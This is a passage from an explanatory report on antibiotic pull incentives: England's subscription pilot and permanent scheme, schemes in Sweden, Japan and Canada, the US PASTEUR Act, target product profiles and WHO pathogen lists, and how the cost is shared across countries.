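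In NICE's *Cefiderocol for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections*, the committee estimated that cefiderocol would provide about 16,200 QALYs. At £20,000 each, these are worth £324 million, or an average of £16.2 million a year over 20 years, so the £10 million annual cap was well below the estimated value. *Recent advances in addressing the market failure of new antimicrobials* gives a figure of about 8,800 QALYs for ceftazidime-avibactam, worth £8.8 million a year on the same basis.

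NICE also considered five benefits to people other than the patient receiving the drug:

| Type of value | Benefit |
|---|---|
| Spectrum | Doctors can replace a drug that kills many kinds of bacteria with a more selective one |
| Transmission | Curing one patient stops the infection from spreading to others |
| Enablement | Surgery, transplants and chemotherapy can go ahead more safely |
| Diversity | Doctors have a wider choice of drugs and can rely less on any one of them |
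| Insurance | An effective drug is ready if resistance suddenly gets worse |

Slower resistance comes mainly from spectrum and diversity value. Insurance value is the hardest to estimate, since it depends on outbreaks that may never happen. In a smaller emergency, a shortage of the antibiotic ceftolozane-tazobactam, English hospitals probably used more cefiderocol instead. In *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England*, specialists rated the two pilot drugs highly for insurance and diversity value.

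Even the benefits to treated patients were uncertain. NICE was most interested in infections with bacteria that make a type of enzyme that destroys carbapenems. Two of the three randomised trials of cefiderocol included only infections that carbapenems could still treat, and the third had very few patients whose bacteria made the enzyme. The researchers therefore relied on laboratory tests of whether the drug stopped bacteria from growing. They asked between five and seven experts to estimate what some of those results would mean for deaths and hospital stays.

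The number of patients mattered just as much. The researchers estimated that between 600 and 1,300 people a year in England would be eligible for cefiderocol, but the committee thought the true number was at least twice as high. If the committee's final estimate was double the true figure, the drug was worth about £8.1 million a year instead of £16.2 million. Because the fee was capped at £10 million, the NHS would then have overpaid by about £2 million a year instead of £8 million.

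### What the pilot could show

The pilot showed that a health service can value an antibiotic without counting sales, write a contract based on that value and pay for the drug through ordinary hospital purchasing. NHS England based its permanent scheme on the pilot's contract but replaced the valuation method with what NICE calls a "more pragmatic approach" in *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*.

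There is less evidence on supply and use. The contracts included conditions on both, but Rebecca Glover of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine wrote in November 2023 that she had seen no robust evaluation and no performance measures set in advance. Since May 2023, a national registry described in *The UK Antimicrobial Registry (UKAR)* has collected data on patients treated with the two drugs. The registry can help show how well the drugs work, but it started ten months after the contracts, so it can't provide a comparison with earlier use.

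It would also be difficult to show that the flat fee improved stewardship, because English hospitals control these drugs in other ways. In *Ceftazidime/avibactam and cefiderocol use in adults in a South London Trust*, Kmentt, Thangarajah and colleagues (2023) report that doctors could use the drugs only for certain severe infections and had to report each use, and that hospitals paid most of the drug cost after a discount of 19% to 33%. Doctors under these rules might have prescribed the same amount whatever the manufacturer earned.

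The pilot could not show whether the contracts affected global investment. Both drugs existed before the contracts, and investors deciding whether to start a new project would look ten years ahead and consider income from every large market. England's £10 million, roughly $13 million, is about 5% of the $260 million a year that Evans and colleagues calculated an antibiotic needs for an 11% return. Even a large increase in worldwide research after 2022 would have been hard to attribute to two English contracts.

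### The permanent scheme

The new scheme covers the whole United Kingdom, although each nation sets its own fees. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out the process:

1. A company applies with a drug that recently won UK approval or expects it soon. The first round also accepts drugs that met the pilot's criteria.
2. A panel checks that the drug works against bacteria on the WHO priority list. The company must also meet environmental standards for manufacturing and accept the contract's terms on supply. Its sales staff may not earn more by selling more of the drug.
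3. The NHS decides which patients and uses the assessment will cover.
4. Experts convened by NICE score the company's evidence.
5. The score determines the annual fee.

There are 17 scoring criteria, in three groups: effectiveness and unmet need, pharmacological benefit, and benefit to the health system. Activity against WHO's priority bacteria has the largest weight, 12.2%, and stability in storage the smallest, 2.7%. The fees for England are:

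| Band | Share of the maximum score | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 80% or more | £20 million |
| Critical | 70–79% | £15 million |
| Priority | 60–69% | £10 million |
| Important | 50–59% | £5 million |

A drug that scores less than 50% gets no subscription, but its maker can still sell it to the NHS in the usual way. The total budget is £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. If England alone spent all of it, it could pay for five drugs in the top band or twenty in the lowest.

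Points are easier to apply than a 20-year model of resistant infections, and they let the experts give credit for benefits that nobody can convert into QALYs. But the fee is no longer based on an estimate of what the drug is worth. Small differences in judgement can also change the fee substantially. A drug with 80% of the points earns £5 million a year more than one with 79%, or £75 million more over 15 years, the longest contract the guidance allows.

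Companies can't count on 15 years, however. The first contract is for three, and NHS England may later move the drug to another band or end the contract if the drug has become less valuable. This protects the NHS from paying for an outdated antibiotic but makes companies' income hard to predict. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a British research organisation, warned in 2023 that unpredictable criteria, scores and contract lengths would deter investors, and that payments in the two lower bands were too small to encourage research. To see how the system might work, the OHE had invented five realistic antibiotics for *Proposals for a Novel UK Antimicrobial Subscription Model* and scored them with help from five clinical experts.

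OHE is right about the lower bands. Even the top English fee, roughly $26 million, is only a tenth of the $260 million target. *UK antibiotic subscription model key to supporting antibiotic investment*, from the British drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, reports that mission-led investors called the UK payment crucial, while institutional investors said they would often put financial considerations first.

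The scheme has also been slow to start. NHS England had expected to take six to eight months from advertising a contract to signing it. In August 2024 it invited bids for contracts due to begin in April 2026 (*Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England*). In June 2026 the health minister Sharon Hodgson told Parliament that awards were likely in November and that contracts would start in the first quarter of 2027 (*Antimicrobials*, 2026). The government's December 2026 progress report also gives 2027 as the starting date, according to Marshall (2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027, while more 'sustained action' needed*). On this schedule, contracts will start about two and a half years after the invitation to bid. A large company can wait that long, but many small antibiotic developers have less than a year's cash.

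### Sweden, Japan and Canada

Sweden's scheme began in 2020, two years before England's pilot. Hospitals pay for each use, and the state makes up the difference if a drug's sales fall below a guaranteed minimum. *Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use* adds that the manufacturer can earn a bonus if sales are unexpectedly high. The guarantee gives companies a reason to supply a small country where they might otherwise sell almost nothing. The bonus works against delinkage, although a company would gain little from promoting a drug that Swedish doctors rarely need.

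Japan and Canada have chosen similar guarantees for their pilots:

| Country | What the company receives | Delinkage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Fixed annual fee | Full | Pilot contracts from 2022, permanent scheme from 2027 |
| Sweden | Payment per use, with a guaranteed minimum | Partial | In operation since 2020 |
| Japan | Sales income, with a guaranteed minimum | Partial | Pilot, beginning with cefiderocol |
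| Canada | Sales income, with a guaranteed minimum | Partial | Pilot, with a national list of priority bacteria |

A guaranteed minimum is cheaper for a government than a full subscription when the drug sells reasonably well, because the state pays only the shortfall. It is also easier to introduce, since hospitals can keep buying as before. But a guarantee just high enough to keep an existing drug on sale does not cover any research costs. The three guarantees are therefore better suited to securing access to existing antibiotics than to encouraging new ones.

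Japan also offers higher prices, faster review and longer data protection for some new medicines. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) found that these older incentives had no conditions on stewardship. Higher prices make stewardship harder, because a company earns more from each additional sale.

### The PASTEUR Act

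The United States could have a much greater effect on research because its proposed payments are much larger. Under the PASTEUR Act, the federal government would sign subscription contracts worth between $75 million and $300 million a year for critically needed antibiotics and antifungals, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. Even the smallest contract would exceed the $46 million that recent antibiotics have earned on average worldwide, and the largest would exceed the $260 million target without payments from any other country.

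The bill would provide $6 billion in total. If each contract lasted ten years, that would fund eight contracts at $75 million a year or two at $300 million a year. The government would therefore have to choose between a few contracts large enough to justify new research and a larger number that mainly kept drugs on the market.

According to AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026), a contract would stay in force even if the government later removed the target microbe from its list of threats. Without this term, investors would risk losing the reward because the threat had changed during ten years of development. The health secretary would have to set up an advisory group within 60 days of the bill becoming law.

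Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times, but neither chamber has held a floor vote on it. An earlier version, in a package called Cures 2.0, would have provided $11 billion, according to Pink Sheet's *‘A Game Changer:’ Cures 2.0 Would Provide $11bn In ‘Subscription’ Contracts*. The 2026 version costs less, has a stricter process for deciding which drugs qualify, and extends the stewardship provisions to outpatient care. ContagionLive (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors hoped these changes would win more support from both parties.

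The House version, introduced on 4 February 2026, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Budget Committee. LegiScan's *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026) records no further progress. Senators announced their own version in June. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In its summary of the bill, Senator Bennet's office (2026) cites a Center for Global Development estimate that investing $63 billion a year in antibiotic research and access worldwide would bring $1.7 trillion in annual benefits. This is a good reason to take resistance seriously but weak support for the bill, because the programme in the estimate includes access to existing drugs and would spend more than ten times as much every year as the PASTEUR Act would in total.

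### Paying too much for modest drugs

A subscription can reward a drug that differs little from existing ones. A company paid per dose earns nothing unless doctors choose its drug, whereas a subscription pays even for an antibiotic that nobody needs. The panel may also have to judge a drug on weak evidence, as it did with cefiderocol. In England, scores are added across 17 criteria, so a drug that earned half marks on each would qualify for £5 million a year without being outstanding on any of them.

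The better test of a reserve antibiotic, however, is whether it would work when other drugs fail, not whether it is little used. A panel can check this directly by asking whether bacteria that resist existing drugs also survive the new one, and how many alternatives doctors already have. Recarbrio, for example, would have deserved a low fee for infections that three other drugs could treat, and perhaps a higher one for its use against *Pseudomonas*.

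NHS England says its lowest band is for drugs of relatively low clinical value that are still worth controlling. Paying for these drugs is defensible as a way to secure supply. It is less convincing as a way to encourage innovation, because £5 million a year is enough to reward a modest existing drug but too little to attract a valuable new one. With a fixed budget, twenty such contracts would leave nothing for a breakthrough drug. Raising the minimum score would avoid this, but patients might lose access to some useful drugs.

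The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) puts the cost of treating resistant infections in England at £180 million a year, so a £100 million subscription budget will be worthwhile only if the drugs save lives or prevent that cost from growing. The committee called the English model "world-leading" but found that the government had missed four of its five domestic targets on resistance. Subscriptions do not address several of the causes the committee identified, including slow adoption of diagnostic tests and poor hospital buildings.

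### Access in other countries

A subscription secures a drug for the country that pays. Resistant infections are often a greater problem in poorer countries, where the manufacturer may never apply for approval. Anderson and colleagues compared nine groups of existing incentives and found that only four included conditions on patient access. They defined access to include secure supplies at home as well as availability in poorer countries, so even those four may not help patients abroad. Of the incentives compared, the English and Swedish schemes placed the most complete set of obligations on companies, but the team included employees of NICE and Shionogi, which both took part in the English pilot.

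Governments could make payment depend on a plan to register the drug abroad, supply it at an affordable price or license it to other manufacturers. Companies can accept this more easily when their income doesn't depend on sales, since they no longer rely on high prices to recover their costs. But, as with CARB-X's access plans, a small developer may be unable to afford registration in dozens of countries. Anderson and colleagues suggest that countries agree on a few essential conditions, such as activity against priority bacteria and basic stewardship, and add others as they become better able to monitor compliance.

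The size of the payment should also matter. Rex and Outterson estimate that keeping an antibiotic on the market costs about $35 million a year, several times the lowest English fee. A company that receives £5 million from England could reasonably refuse to supply the rest of the world in return. A company with a PASTEUR contract worth $75 million or more could afford to do much more, so a strict access condition would be most useful in those contracts.

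## Deciding which results deserve a reward

The sponsor of a pull incentive has to write a test of success before the result exists. If the test is too easy, the reward goes to products of little value, as when old drugs won American vouchers. If it is too hard, companies may not try. Sponsors usually set out the test in a target product profile (TPP). Many antibiotic funders use WHO's list of dangerous bacteria to decide which infections matter most.

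### What a target product profile contains

A TPP describes a product that does not exist yet, or that nobody has finished developing. It states what the product is for and who should receive it, then sets a minimum for each important property and often an ideal as well. CARB-X (2024) published a short one for a vaccine against *Staphylococcus aureus*, the species that includes MRSA. Its main entries are:

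| Property | Acceptable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults at risk of invasive infection | Also prevents skin infections and pneumonia |
| Population | Over-65s and pregnant women | All ages, including pregnant women |
| Efficacy | Above 50% | Above 70% |
| Length of protection | One year | Five years |
| Doses | Two, a month apart | One |

The profile for the pneumococcal advance market commitment (AMC) had 13 compulsory requirements, including ones on safety, storage and the number of doses. WHO's vaccine advisory group approved it in 2007. The AMC's independent committee endorsed it in December 2008, after a month's delay while WHO checked new data on which strains cause disease.

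Those data mattered because pneumococcus has about 90 serotypes, which differ in their outer sugar coat, and a vaccine protects mainly against the serotypes it contains. The profile required a vaccine to include serotypes 1, 5 and 14. Its serotypes also had to account for at least 60% of the bacteria found in children with invasive disease, such as blood infections and meningitis, in the vaccine's target region. *Systematic Evaluation of Serotypes Causing Invasive Pneumococcal Disease among Children Under Five* (Johnson, Deloria-Knoll and colleagues, 2010) describes the evidence, which came from 169 studies in 70 countries. Just seven serotypes caused 58% to 66% of invasive disease in every region.

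Gavi's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* explains the choice of 60%. In simplified form:

reduction in invasive disease = share of disease the vaccine's serotypes cause × efficacy against those serotypes

In a trial in the Gambia, vaccination had reduced invasive disease by 50% and child deaths from all causes by 16%. An analysis based on that trial had found vaccination cost-effective for most poor countries. Across trials, efficacy against the serotypes in a vaccine averaged 88%. To match the 50% reduction in the Gambia, a vaccine therefore needed to include the serotypes responsible for 57% of invasive disease (50% divided by 88%). The profile's minimum was slightly higher.

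Applying the same formula to the vaccines that already existed, or nearly did, gives:

| Vaccine | Has serotypes 1, 5 and 14 | Coverage across regions | Expected reduction where coverage is lowest | Meets the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the profile | Yes | 60% | 53% | – |
| Prevenar (7 serotypes) | Only 14 | 49–82% | 43% | No |
| GSK's Synflorix (10 serotypes) | Yes | 70–84% | 62% | Yes |
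| Pfizer's Prevenar 13 | Yes | 74–88% | 65% | Yes |

The original Prevenar came close to qualifying for the reward. It covered 82% of pneumococcal disease in North America, but it lacked two of the three most common serotypes in the countries Gavi supports. WHO's advisers had still recommended it for developing countries with a high burden of disease, but a product can be worth using without deserving a reward meant to bring about a better one.

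WHO checked eight of the 13 requirements as part of prequalification, its assessment of vaccines that UN agencies buy. The independent committee judged the other five, including serotypes and dosing schedule. Pfizer applied in January 2010, and WHO prequalified Prevenar 13 on 19 August. Four days later, nine committee members went through the requirements in a 90-minute conference call and unanimously accepted the vaccine, according to Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2010).

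Even a detailed profile left room for judgement. A new vaccine had to produce an immune response no worse than a licensed vaccine's, but comparing vaccines with many components is difficult. WHO and the committee agreed in advance that WHO would have to use its discretion.

### How WHO ranks bacteria

A TPP describes one product, but a sponsor of antibiotics must first decide which bacteria to target. WHO (2017) published its first list of priority bacteria to steer research towards the most urgent needs. The list ranked 12 families of bacteria as critical, high or medium priority.

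Sati, Carrara and colleagues (2025), in *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024*, explain how WHO produced the current version. An advisory group of 23 experts rated 24 types of resistant bacteria on eight criteria:

- the share of infected patients who die
- the number of infections
- the disability they cause
- the ten-year trend in resistance
- how easily the bacteria spread
- how well existing measures prevent infection
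- how treatable the infections are
- whether drugs in development are likely to meet the need

To weight the criteria, WHO surveyed a larger group of experts, 79 of whom responded. The survey repeatedly asked them to choose between two alternatives, for instance a bacterium that kills many patients but is easy to treat and one that kills few but is hard to treat. Software worked out from a typical expert's 43 answers how much each criterion mattered. A bacterium's score is then roughly:

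score = Σ (weight of criterion × rating on that criterion)

Ratings run from 0 for the least worrying level to 1 for the most worrying. Experts from poorer countries gave somewhat different weights from the group as a whole:

| Criterion | All experts | Experts from low- and lower-middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Treatability | 21% | 17% |
| Mortality | 16% | 17% |
| Number of infections | 11% | 14% |
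| Drugs in development | 8% | 6% |

Under the overall weights, the worst rating for treatability adds 21 points and the worst for mortality adds 16. Experts from poorer countries weighted the two equally. But the final ranking changed little when Sati and colleagues recalculated it for different groups of experts or left out the least consistent respondents. The second check is reassuring because 14% of the experts contradicted themselves on both questions that the survey repeated.

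WHO's tiers are less robust than its ranking. WHO calls the top quarter of scores critical and the bottom quarter medium, so some bacteria will always be critical, however mild the whole list is. It also puts related bacteria in the tier of the highest-ranked one. Three kinds of CRE, the gut bacteria that survive carbapenems, ranked first, fifth and twelfth, and all three count as critical. A developer whose drug works only against the twelfth can therefore claim a critical target.

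The best-known dispute over the 2017 list was about tuberculosis, which WHO left out because the disease was already an established priority with its own programmes. Campaigners objected that funders would take the list as a guide to what mattered. Their concern has some support, because tuberculosis research was underfunded even though the disease was an established priority, but this does not show that listing it would have brought in more money.

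When WHO revised its 2017 list in 2024, it added tuberculosis that resists rifampicin, a main drug against the disease, and placed it in the critical tier after a separate analysis with parallel criteria. It dropped five entries, including resistant *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers. It raised *Shigella*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, from medium to high. It lowered carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from critical to high, possibly because resistance had fallen in at least one region.

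Revisions like these keep the list up to date but are awkward for developers. A company that began work on a *Pseudomonas* drug in 2017 would have seen its target downgraded about three years before it could expect approval. Under the PASTEUR Act, a contract would still be honoured if its target later left the US threat list, but this would protect only companies that had already signed a contract.

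### Where to set the threshold

A pass-or-fail test has the most influence on products that are close to passing. A company whose product already passes comfortably earns no extra reward for improving it, and a company whose product falls far short may give up.

A low threshold encourages small variations on known drugs. If a sponsor rewarded any antibiotic that kills a critical bacterium, the fourth drug to overcome the same type of resistance would earn as much as the first. According to Piddock and colleagues, WHO found few real innovations among the antibiotics approved between 2010 and 2019, and many later candidates pair an existing drug with a "resistance breaker", as Recarbrio does. Such combinations can save lives, but they are also the cheapest way to meet a low threshold.

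Requiring a new antibiotic to have no known cross-resistance, one of WHO's innovation criteria, would exclude many of these drugs, and might exclude some good ones. Most of the candidates that WHO counted as innovative in 2025 had too little data to establish whether they had cross-resistance, so a sponsor would have to decide whether a candidate without that data fails the requirement.

The pneumococcal profile can illustrate the drawback of a high threshold. Raising the minimum coverage from 60% to 80% would have required two to eight more serotypes in most regions and 14 more in Asia. Manufacturers have to attach each serotype's sugar to a protein separately, so every addition makes the vaccine harder and more expensive to produce. Synflorix and Prevenar 13 would each have missed the 80% minimum in at least one region.

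At 88% efficacy, a vaccine with 80% coverage would prevent 70% of invasive disease, compared with 53% at the minimum efficacy the donors chose. The benefit is a third larger, so if the chance of meeting the lower threshold were 80%, setting the higher threshold would be worthwhile only if the chance of meeting it were above 60%. The extra years of development would strengthen the case for the lower threshold.

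A profile can also be written too early, before anyone knows which approach will work. Vaccines based on proteins that nearly all pneumococci share could protect against almost every serotype, so a rule about serotypes 1, 5 and 14 makes little sense for them. The profile allowed protein vaccines but left their requirements for later because scientists had not agreed how to show that one worked, so a company developing one could not know what it would have to prove. This gap probably did little harm. SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) describes a protein vaccine from the Swiss company Virometix that is still in early trials.

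The profile also did not address a problem with GSK's packaging. GSK supplied Synflorix in two-dose vials without preservative, so health workers must throw away any opened vial at the end of a session. The vials met the written requirement, but WHO feared that staff would confuse them with ones they could keep after opening. It asked GSK for a year-long study in Kenya, which helped delay the vaccine in other countries by nearly a year. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013) suggests that future sponsors let companies ask for a ruling on such questions before they invest. That would have helped GSK, which complained that it had raised the matter in 2007 and received no clear answer until 2009.

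### Did profiles and lists change what companies developed?

The pneumococcal profile cannot have shaped the first two vaccines that qualified. Pfizer's 13-serotype vaccine was in human trials by 2004 and GSK's vaccine was in phase 3 by 2005, at least two years before WHO's advisers approved the profile.

The profile may have influenced later manufacturers. An executive at the Serum Institute of India told Dalberg that it helped the company choose its serotypes. The company's later vaccine, Pneumosil, fits this account. Serum Institute of India's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025) lists ten serotypes, including all seven of the most common worldwide. Unlike Synflorix, Pneumosil omits serotype 18C, which matters more in regions with many rich countries, and includes 6A and 19A. But the profile did not require either addition, so the published data on serotypes may have mattered more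 than the threshold.

Other manufacturers gave the profile less credit. One executive said that existing vaccines already showed what to aim for, and another thought the minimum was too low to win orders. Six companies had also developed a five-in-one childhood vaccine for Gavi's market without any such profile. This evidence supports Dalberg's conclusion that a detailed profile is less necessary when a good product already exists to copy. We can learn little from it about products with no predecessor, whose developers need more guidance.

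Since 2017, regulators have approved at least 13 antibiotics against bacteria on WHO's priority list. Supporters of the list cite these approvals, but they are weak evidence that it worked. A project that began in response to the list would be due for approval in about 2027, so most of the 13 drugs must have come from earlier decisions.

The pipeline is not yet a fair test of the list's influence either. Piddock and colleagues report that in 2022 only one antibiotic in phase 3 was active against all four of the bacteria WHO then considered critical. Five of the seven high-priority bacteria had between zero and three candidates at any stage. These figures show that new drugs were still needed, but not what companies would have done without a list. The list's influence is easier to see in funders' rules. England's subscription scheme, for example, accepts only drugs that work against bacteria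 on the list. If the list changes what companies develop, it will probably be because funders use it to decide what to pay for.

### Guarding against a bad test

Graded payments reduce the harm from setting the threshold in the wrong place. The pneumococcal AMC paid the same top-up for every qualifying dose, so a vaccine with 61% coverage would have earned as much per dose as one with 85%. England's fee bands give a company a reason to exceed the minimum.

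Independent committees protect against donors or companies that may want a weak product to pass. A separate panel appoints the AMC committee's members and reviews their conflicts of interest. One member left in 2008 because he had taken a job at the Gates Foundation, one of the AMC's donors. The committee unanimously approved all four applications that GSK and Pfizer made between 2010 and 2017, two of them for new vial sizes. Both vaccines met the profile easily, so it is hard to tell how strict the committee would have been with a doubtful product.

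Once companies have invested, they also need protection from sponsors raising the threshold. Only the committee could change the AMC's requirements, and only to make them less strict. Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Meeting* (2008) records that later updates to the serotype data would not change what suppliers had to do. The drawback is that a vaccine stays eligible even if the serotypes causing disease change. Loosening the requirements can also hurt a company that has already paid to meet the stricter ones, because it lets in cheaper competitors.

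The AMC guarded against outdated rules by letting countries choose which vaccines to buy. A vaccine that passed the committee's review became eligible for the subsidy, but the fund paid only if a country requested it. Countries could use newer or more local data than the committee did, and they paid a small part of the price. Dalberg calculated that the contracts guaranteed manufacturers only 6% of the contracts' value. GSK and Pfizer considered this too little to affect their decisions and wanted firmer guarantees. But a sponsor that guarantees most of the purchases loses much of the check that countries' choices provide.

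Orders are a better test of whether countries want a product than of whether it is good value. UNITAG (2022), Uganda's vaccine advisory group, judged Synflorix, Prevenar 13 and Pneumosil comparable in safety, efficacy and effect on disease, which would normally favour the cheapest. Yet only nine low- and middle-income countries use the lowest-cost pneumococcal vaccine, according to SECURE PCV. A manufacturer had given Dalberg a likely reason in an interview years earlier. It said countries paid the same contribution whichever vaccine they chose, so they had little reason to save donors money and would prefer the one with more serotypes.

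Sales are a poor measure of a reserve antibiotic's value, because hospitals should seldom use it. Under a subscription, the health service that pays the fee also treats the patients, so it has some reason to choose drugs that are useful to them. With a voucher, a regulator decides whether the drug qualifies for the reward, even if no health service would choose to buy it.

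## How countries share, or avoid, the cost

Even when governments know which antibiotics deserve a reward, they have to agree on who pays. Each government has a reason to let others pay, because a company may sell a new antibiotic in countries that contributed nothing to the reward, and those countries also gain when patients elsewhere stop passing on resistant infections.

### A game with three countries

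Suppose companies will develop an antibiotic only if they can expect a reward of $4 billion. A large country would gain $3 billion from the drug, a middle-sized one $1.5 billion and a small one $0.5 billion. Together they would gain $5 billion, so the reward is worth paying, but no country would pay it alone. Splitting the bill in proportion to their benefits, they would pay $2.4 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.4 billion. Their net gains, in billions of dollars, are:

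| Country | All three pay | The small country waits and the others pay | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Middle-sized | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Small | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

The small country does best by waiting, because the other two still gain more than they pay if they cover its share. The middle-sized country cannot safely wait, because without its money the others would have to pay $4 billion for benefits of $3.5 billion, and they would drop the project. A country should therefore pay if the drug depends on its contribution and the contribution is smaller than its benefit. But governments can misjudge whether their money is needed, and if the middle-sized country wrongly believes that the others will go ahead without it, no country gets the drug.

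Now suppose the large country would gain $5 billion. It would pay the whole reward and still come out $1 billion ahead, so the other two can wait for it to pay. It could threaten to withdraw unless they contribute, but they would have little reason to believe it, because withdrawing would cost the large country $1 billion.

The United Kingdom would get back less than it spent if it paid for new antibiotics alone. The Center for Global Development assumed that each antibiotic needs a reward of $4.5 billion, shared among the EU and the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US). The UK would pay 6.4%, or $286 million per drug, and get back $2.50 for every dollar over ten years. If it paid the whole reward and received the same benefits, it would get back only 16 cents per dollar in ten years, or 70 cents in thirty.

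Even paying its share may not be in the UK's narrow interest. At a return of $2.50 per dollar, the payment equals 40% of the benefit, so the UK would do better to promise nothing unless its absence would cut the number of new antibiotics by more than 40%. Over thirty years, the return is $11 per dollar and this threshold falls to 9%. Removing the UK's 6.4% of the reward is unlikely to cut the number of new antibiotics by 40% and might not cut it by even 9%.

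The United States might gain enough to pay the entire reward alone. *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline by implementing new R&D pull incentives*, from the international drug industry's trade association, IFPMA, cites research that estimates an average return to the G7 and the EU of five to one over ten years. The US accounts for about 41% of their combined GDP. If its return matched the average, it would get back about $2 for every dollar it spent, even paying alone. At the UK's lower rate of return, it would just break even.

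### How large the reward has to be

The most widely used estimates come from Kevin Outterson, the head of CARB-X. Outterson (2021), in *Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines*, calculated the income that would make an antibiotic worth developing, using the same kind of net present value model as the earlier example. The model covers 26 years, from the first chemical improvements to the arrival of generic copies. Brassel, Firth and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Value-Based Delinked Pull Incentive*, summarise the results, which are worldwide totals per drug:

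| Type of reward | Best estimate ($ billion) | Range ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year subscription, covering the whole of development | 4.2 | 3.3–8.9 |
| Ten-year subscription, for a company that buys a drug ready for phase 2 for $500 million | 3.1 | 2.2–4.8 |
| Payment at approval, with the company keeping its sales income | 2.2 | 1.5–4.8 |

The results depend heavily on how much grants contribute, how well the drug would sell and how often candidates succeed. The model assumes that grants cover half of preclinical costs, so cuts to these grants would raise the reward needed.

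Several earlier studies had estimated about $1 billion. One allowed only $10 million for costs after approval, whereas other researchers had put these at $354 million. In a newsletter about the paper, Outterson (2021), who had co-written two of the earlier reports, also criticised them for overestimating sales and preclinical success. The newsletter's best estimate of the payment at approval is $1.6 billion, lower than the figure Brassel and colleagues report. On either estimate, this option costs governments less at first, but health systems must also pay for the doses they use.

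Outterson published the model's data and code so others can check it, but the estimates leave a lot of room for disagreement. The highest estimate for the whole of development is nearly three times the lowest, and the $2.6 billion that Evans and colleagues calculated for an 11% return is below both. The estimates also cover only what would attract developers, and a particular antibiotic could be worth much more or less than that to patients.

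### Dividing the bill by GDP

Goh and colleagues, including Outterson, started from the $3.1 billion estimate, or $310 million a year for ten years. Adjusting for the rising cost of medical research brought this to $363 million a year in 2024 dollars, with a range of $258 million to $562 million. They then divided it by economic size:

country's share = annual reward × country's GDP ÷ combined GDP of the G7 and EU

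| Country | Share of GDP | Low ($ million a year) | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.6% | 105 | 147 | 228 |
| EU (27 countries) | 40.4% | 104 | 147 | 227 |
| – Germany | 8.7% | 22 | 32 | 49 |
| – France | 6.2% | 16 | 23 | 35 |
| – Italy | 5.1% | 13 | 19 | 29 |
| Japan | 9.3% | 24 | 34 | 52 |
| United Kingdom | 6.0% | 15 | 22 | 34 |
| Canada | 3.7% | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| Total | 100% | 258 | 363 | 562 |

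These amounts are per antibiotic. Goh and colleagues would reduce a country's share if it had already helped pay for the drug's clinical trials. A government that gave $100 million for trials would owe $10 million less each year.

GDP is easy to measure and reflects a country's ability to pay, but not how much it needs the drug. If contributions were based on GDP, a rich country with little antibiotic resistance could owe more than it expects to gain, which would make it more likely to refuse to pay.

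A country's share also depends on who else pays. Starting from $4.2 billion, Brassel and colleagues put the UK's share at £23 million a year if only the G7 countries pay. It falls to about £12 million if the rest of the EU and the G20, a larger group that includes India and other middle-income countries, also pay. In their report, which the British drug industry funded, they consider it very unlikely that the whole G20 would take part.

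The English pilot's cap of £10 million a year was below both figures. The permanent scheme pays more, up to £20 million a year in England. Goh and colleagues put the maximum for the whole UK at £23.7 million, or about $30 million. If the lower fees increase in the same proportion, the UK totals compare with its share as follows:

| Fee in England | Approximate UK total ($ million a year) | Compared with the UK's share |
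|---|---|---|
| £20 million | 30 | Between the middle and high estimates |
| £15 million | 22 | Equal to the middle estimate |
| £10 million | 15 | Equal to the low estimate |
| £5 million | 7.5 | Half the low estimate |

The UK will therefore pay its share of the middle estimate only for drugs in the top two bands. This is reasonable if weaker drugs deserve less than an average reward.

Goh and colleagues also conclude that the UK has already met its yearly share for the two pilot drugs, about $17 million and $19 million. But the pilot fee was at most about $12 million, so they seem to have added hospitals' purchases to it. Under the cefiderocol contract, NHS England deducts those purchases from the fee, so adding them would count the same money twice.

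Ordinary sales also count towards a country's share. Italy is the only G7 country whose cumulative sales of both drugs have reached the middle target, possibly because resistance there leads doctors to use more of them. A country can therefore pay its share by using a lot of a reserve antibiotic, which a delinked reward is not meant to encourage. Italy has since given new antibiotics access to a fund for innovative medicines worth $100 million a year, according to IFPMA.

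Because sales count toward the guarantee, governments may have to add much less than the full amount. If the EU had guaranteed its share for ceftazidime-avibactam from 2015, it would have paid at most $468 million over six years and nothing afterwards, compared with $1.14 billion for ten full annual payments. But this drug and cefiderocol are the best-selling of the recent antibiotics, so most others would need a larger top-up.

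If Congress passes the PASTEUR Act, the US could pay far more than its share. The largest contract it allows, $300 million a year, is twice the American share of the middle estimate and 83% of the worldwide total. A contract that size would greatly help research but also give other governments a good reason to wait.

### What a country loses by waiting

A country that pays nothing toward developing an antibiotic still benefits from new knowledge and from slower spread of resistant bacteria abroad, but it may not get the drug. Registering and supplying an antibiotic in another country costs money, and companies often put this off where they expect few sales.

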